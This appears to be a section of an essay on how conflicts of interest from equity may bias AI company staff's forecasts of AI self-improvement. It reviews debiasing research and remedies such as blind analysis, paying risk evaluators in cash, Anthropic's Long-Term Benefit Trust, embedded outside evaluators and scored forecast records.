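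### Seeing bias in other people

The "bias blind spot" is people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight biases to Stanford students and asked how much they and the average American showed each one. One of the eight was letting self-interest affect one's view of the greater good. The students rated themselves as less biased than the average American and, in further surveys, than their classmates. They admitted failings that are hard to miss in oneself, such as procrastination, more readily than they admitted biases.

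In a second study, students compared themselves with their peers on various good and bad qualities, and most rated themselves better than average. Pronin and colleagues then told them that people tend to overrate themselves in this way and asked how accurate their ratings had been. Of the students who had rated themselves better than average, 24% accepted that the bias might have affected them, 63% said their ratings were accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

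Some of those students were better than average, and some people are less biased than others. The study shows that many people must be wrong about themselves, but not which ones. So the Anthropic employee may be right that his shares hardly affect him, but many people who are wrong about themselves would say the same.

Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior*, investigated the cause of the bias blind spot, people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. They found that people judge their own bias mainly by looking inwards for a biased thought or motive, but judge other people's bias more by their behaviour. The blind spot persisted even when observers could learn what the other person had been thinking, so it was not simply a result of other people's thoughts being hidden. Participants stopped claiming to be less biased than others only after learning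 how much of judgement happens outside awareness.

By this standard, the employee's remarks about his pledge and his taxes are better evidence than his remark about what he notices, because they concern his behaviour. They are still weak evidence about forecasts, since someone can be generous with money and careless about tax and still remember Claude's successes more easily than its failures.

Intelligence doesn't seem to help people see their own biases. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, tested undergraduates, 482 of them in the first study, on classic errors of reasoning and asked how prone they and others were to each. People with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors, so admitting a probable bias does not reduce it.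 Carlsmith's admission makes him a more honest witness, but readers can't tell from it how far to adjust his forecasts.

### Naming the bias and listing weaknesses

Researchers have also used the bargaining experiments, in which participants acted as plaintiff or defendant in a motorcyclist's $100,000 suit against a driver, to test remedies for self-serving bias. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, report that participants who read about the bias before negotiating were just as far apart in their predictions, and just as likely to fail to settle, as those who had not. The warning did change what they expected of their opponents, but they apparently assumed that only the other side would be biased.

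In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) added a task. After reading the case, some participants learned about the bias, were told that it could arise from not thinking about the weaknesses in one's own case, and had to list those weaknesses. The table shows the results beside those of the 1995 experiment, which varied when people learned which side they were on.

| Experiment | Condition | Gap between the two sides' predictions | Pairs that failed to settle |
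|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Learned their side before reading the case | $18,555 | 28% |
| 1995 | Learned their side after reading the case | $6,936 | 6% |
| 1997 | No remedy | $21,783 | 35% |
| 1997 | Learned about the bias and listed weaknesses | $4,674 | 4% |

The 1997 trial was small. Nine of the 26 pairs without a remedy failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs with it, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. Because the second group both learned about the bias and listed weaknesses, the trial alone can't separate the effects of the two, but the warning had had no effect on its own. Considering the other side's point of view is not enough either. In another experiment that Babcock and Loewenstein describe, participants wrote an essay arguing their opponent's case, and if anything their predictions moved further apart.

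Listing weaknesses probably worked because participants could find them in the case file. An AI researcher listing the best reasons why his 2028 date might be too early would know some of them, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, but the most important obstacle may be one that nobody has noticed yet. Prompts to consider other scenarios did not help the founders who forecast their own sales. Still, listing such reasons takes very little effort, and an AI company could require it in any report that forecasts self-improvement.

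Training can also reduce some biases. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues randomly assigned people either to play a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback on their biases or to watch an educational video. The biases included confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks) and the blind spot itself. Compared with people's earlier scores, the game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by about 19% both times.

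These are large effects for a single session, but the questions had known answers and participants had no large financial stake in them. A smaller blind spot may also mean only that people rate themselves closer to others, which according to West and colleagues does not make them reason better. No published trial has trained people with a large stake and then checked their forecasts, so training might reduce careless errors at an AI company without reducing errors that favor what staff want to believe.

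### Judging before the stake is known

Other procedures try to keep people's stakes from influencing their judgement, so nobody has to notice a bias. The simplest is to have people judge before they learn what they stand to gain. If they don't yet know which answer would benefit them, they can't search their memory for reasons to favour it. This helped the financial advisers who evaluated investments before hearing about their bonus, and in the 1995 bargaining experiment it cut the gap between the two sides by more than 60%.

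AI company staff already know that they own shares, but a company could record their views earlier by asking every job candidate for dated forecasts before discussing pay. An outside body could keep the answers. Carlsmith has something like this baseline, since he published many of his main views about AI before he joined Anthropic. He counts this as an advantage, but he declined to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' opinions, because he might learn that they were right. That is reasonable, but it shows the limit of the method. If he predicts earlier dates after two years at Anthropic, his old writings will show how far his views have moved but not whether equity or evidence moved them. A candidate who wants the job may also give the answer she thinks the company would like.

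A company can also decide how to measure something before anyone sees the result. Physicists sometimes have a computer add a secret number to their data, which is removed only after they have settled every choice about the analysis. This prevents them from ending their search for mistakes as soon as they like the answer. MacCoun and Perlmutter recommended this method to other scientists in *Blind Analysis* (2015). An AI company could ask engineers to grade research without telling them whether a person, its own model or a rival's model did the work. It could also define in advance what counts as a "sustained" doubling of its pace.

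Blinding protects against bias only in judgements that a company can separate from their consequences. Even then, engineers may recognise their own model's style, and someone still has to choose the tasks. Blinding cannot help much with forecasts of when AI will do all of AI research, because any employee making one knows which answer would make her richer.

### Cash instead of equity

Scholl proposed removing the financial stake by paying the staff who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release in cash instead of equity. He pointed out that nearly all AI company staff, including these, receive much of their pay in equity. Stopping a release would probably lower the share price, so they would lose money by raising the alarm. Regulators already bar accountants from owning shares in companies they audit for the same reason.

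No experiment has tested cash pay at an AI company. In the laboratory, wishful thinking hardly changed when Engelmann and colleagues made a possible loss fifty times larger. If the same is true of equity, halving evaluators' shares would do little to reduce their wishful thinking, and only removing the shares would help.

The strongest objection in the discussion under *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* was that equity makes a warning more convincing, because colleagues can see that the warning costs the evaluator money. Evaluators paid like everyone else may also seem less like outsiders, so the company might be more willing to respect a costly decision. The commenter who raised this objection still favoured cash. Another replied that a company should act on the estimate of risk, not on how loyal the evaluator seems. The objection also assumes that the evaluator issues a warning,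 which she won't do if her shares have sincerely persuaded her that the system is safe.

Paying evaluators in cash would not be expensive. Another commenter put a mid-level researcher's pay at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for 200 evaluators would cost roughly $110 million a year, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in June 2026. Carlsmith's worry about recruitment applies only if the company does not replace the equity with cash. But a cash salary can't match what equity has turned out to be worth, so some candidates would choose another job.

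Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Testers measure what a system can do, but executives decide how to respond. No salary would replace the stake of the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff who already own shares would also have to sell them, which they mostly cannot do until the company's limits on sales expire. Even an evaluator paid only in cash would have an interest in the company's survival, because she would lose her salary if her findings closed it.

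One commenter suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be both safe and hugely beneficial. Evaluators would then lose by approving a dangerous system. But they would still gain if AI changed the world soon, so this might reduce their bias about danger but not about speed.

### Pledging shares to charity

Giving equity away seems to solve the problem without costing the company its staff, but a donor still wants the shares she gives away to be worth more. Suppose an early Anthropic employee owns 100,000 shares. Before pledging, she gains $100,000 when the price rises by a dollar. She then pledges half, and the company adds three shares for each one. Now a dollar's rise brings her $50,000 and her charities $200,000. If v is how much she values a dollar for her charities compared with a dollar of her own, the rise is worth

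50,000 + 200,000v

This exceeds $100,000 whenever v is more than 0.25. A donor who values her charities' money at least a quarter as much as her own therefore has at least as strong an interest in the share price after pledging as before. For later hires, who can pledge a quarter of their equity with a one-for-one match, the break-even value of v is 0.5. Only a donor who cares little about her charities would become more impartial by pledging, and such a person is unlikely to pledge.

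An Anthropic employee commenting on Carlsmith's post corroborated the matching terms Mint gave. He described his own pledge as legally binding, unlike the founders' promises. He also believed that many colleagues who wanted to give had used the money from earlier share sales to exercise more options, for tax reasons and because they expected the shares to rise. If so, their wish to give led them to invest more in the company whose prospects they were judging.

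Donors can also keep control of what they give. Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Employees may even gain votes by pledging shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) reports that Anthropic issues its staff special Class E shares, which vote on a few matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged.

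A pledge would reduce the conflict more if the charity sold the shares as soon as it could and invested in something unrelated to AI. After the sale, a fall in Anthropic's share price would not hurt the charity. Until then, the donor has the same reason to be optimistic, and lock-ups delay the sale.

### Trustees with nothing to gain

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives people without a stake in the company the power to elect some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law allows directors of a public benefit corporation to balance profit against the public good but gives them no incentive to do so. The company therefore created the trust, which has five trustees. According to the prospectus, the trust's Class T shares have no economic rights, so the trustees gain nothing from them when the company's value rises. Anthropic says that the trustees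 have no other financial stake in the company, and that they choose new trustees in consultation with it.

The trustees do not forecast AI progress, but they could improve the company's forecasts by choosing directors who ask about the forecasts' weaknesses, ask for outside estimates, and do not need an early date to justify their own wealth. No trial has tested this arrangement, and the evidence from other fields is mixed. The aid professionals who misread the minimum-wage table had no money at stake either. Trustees with expertise in AI safety may have held strong opinions about the speed of AI for years, and they depend on the staff for most of what they know about unreleased systems.

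Their power over the board is also less secure than it looks. The trust elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth, whom the board's nominating committee must approve, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. It adds that the founders will probably control that committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei will sit on it. Shareholders elect the other three directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of that vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that just before the listing, one of the trust's four seats was vacant and the chief executive could break ties on the board.

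The founders can also abolish the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more safety tests. Thezvi likewise concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. These two groups have the largest financial interest in such disputes, so the trust gives the least protection against the people with the strongest conflict of interest.

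Before the prospectus, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had already argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that the company had not shown otherwise. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust's designers called it a "modest experiment" and said the stockholder majority needed to override it would grow as the technology became more powerful.

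The trust may gain influence later. According to IBTimes Australia, if the company that holds the founders' special share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which that share and the employees' Class E shares disappear. But if self-improving AI arrives by 2028, the founders will probably still be in charge.

### Outside evaluators inside companies

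In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will do this on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Such evaluators could address the hardest problem in comparing insiders with outsiders, which is that insiders have more information. They would see the same unreleased models and internal measurements as the staff, without owning shares as the staff do. If they forecast a milestone for 2032 and the staff forecast it for 2028, the staff could not explain the gap by saying that they knew more.

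METR's investigation of Anthropic's pace is a partial test, because access led METR to correct both its own expectations and the company's account. But Anthropic kept most of the evidence out of the published report. An evaluator with full access that is allowed to publish little can reassure a regulator, but not a sceptical reader.

The other weakness is that an evaluator paid by the company needs to stay in its favour to keep the work. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where firms used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, randomly chose some factories for a different system. A central fund paid these factories' auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Under the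 old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Under the new one, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much the payment alone mattered. Many of the Indian auditors were probably lying, whereas an AI evaluator could sincerely persuade himself that a valued client is careful. Repeating the measurements would expose either kind of error, because it works regardless of why the first measurement was wrong.

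METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it needs access that they can withdraw. Donors who worry about AI can pay evaluators instead, but they may prefer alarming findings. A levy on all AI companies, with a public body choosing the evaluators, would come closest to the system in Gujarat, but no government has set one up for AI.

Working inside a company could also weaken an evaluator's independence, regardless of pay. If the employee who commented on Carlsmith's post is right that social surroundings distort judgement more than equity does, an evaluator who spends two years working alongside Anthropic's researchers may come to think as they do. Short postings would limit this, but evaluators would gain less of the knowledge that makes them useful. Evaluators could also hope for a job with equity at the company, so they would need a rule against accepting one for some time after the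 posting.

### Recording and scoring forecasts

A record of dated forecasts lets other people measure a bias that the forecaster can't see. The scoring has to reward honesty, and the squared penalty already applied to the mathematics forecasts does. For someone who believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected penalty, counting q² if the event does not happen, is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

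Under the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, a forecaster expects the smallest penalty when she reports the probability she believes. A researcher who thinks an AI system has a 30% chance of completing an experiment alone by March expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says 30% and 0.25 if she says 50%. If her belief is too optimistic, this will become clear once enough outcomes are known.

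Suppose staff give an average probability of 60% to events that happen half the time. To detect this 10-point bias with reasonable confidence, a company would need a hundred or so resolved questions. With n unrelated questions, chance alone moves the share that happen by about 50/√n percentage points, which is 10 points for 25 questions, as large as the bias itself, and 5 points for 100. The company would need more questions if the outcomes of many of them depended on the same new model. At Google, staff traded on questions like these every quarter and their optimism eventually disappeared, so this remedy has the best field evidence, though only for short-term questions.

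If staff with large and small stakes answer the same questions, the company can see any difference between the two groups before any outcome is known. That difference could still come from sorting or seniority, but forecasts the staff made before they were hired would help to separate these explanations.

Anthropic's listing makes the record harder to publish. Under American insider-trading law, an employee who knows something important that investors do not know may not trade the company's shares on it or tip off others who will. Next month's figure for the share of research that Claude leads might count as such information, since the business plan reportedly depends on self-improvement. An employee can generally publish a forecast based on public information in a personal blog post, but a forecast based on unreleased results may break the employee's duty of confidentiality and let readers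 infer those results.

Senior executives also face Regulation FD, which requires a listed company that gives important information to selected investors to share it with the whole market. An executive could breach this rule by privately telling a fund manager, based on internal tests, that automation will come in 2028. Publishing the forecast to everyone would avoid the breach. The law protects some honest errors. A 1995 statute shields a listed company's forecasts from many lawsuits if it gives meaningful warnings, though the shield does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. In its 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about its basis.

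Betting is more restricted than publishing. Federal law forbids directors and senior officers to short their company's shares, which means betting that the price will fall, and many listed companies forbid other staff to short or hedge. Staff who use confidential information to bet on public prediction markets risk breaking a Commodity Futures Trading Commission rule against fraud, as well as their employer's policy. These rules stop insiders from exploiting the public, but they also stop a sceptical employee from profiting by betting against her colleagues, which is how the better traders reduced Google's bias.

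Using play money inside the company avoids some of these difficulties, but the prices could still become inside information. It would be simpler for staff to send dated probabilities to an outside organisation, which would keep them sealed until the company had published the relevant results, then release each group's scores without names. Questions about the first half of 2027 would produce a record by that autumn. Staff would have to agree on what the questions meant before answering them, so no one could choose an easier definition of self-improvement afterwards.
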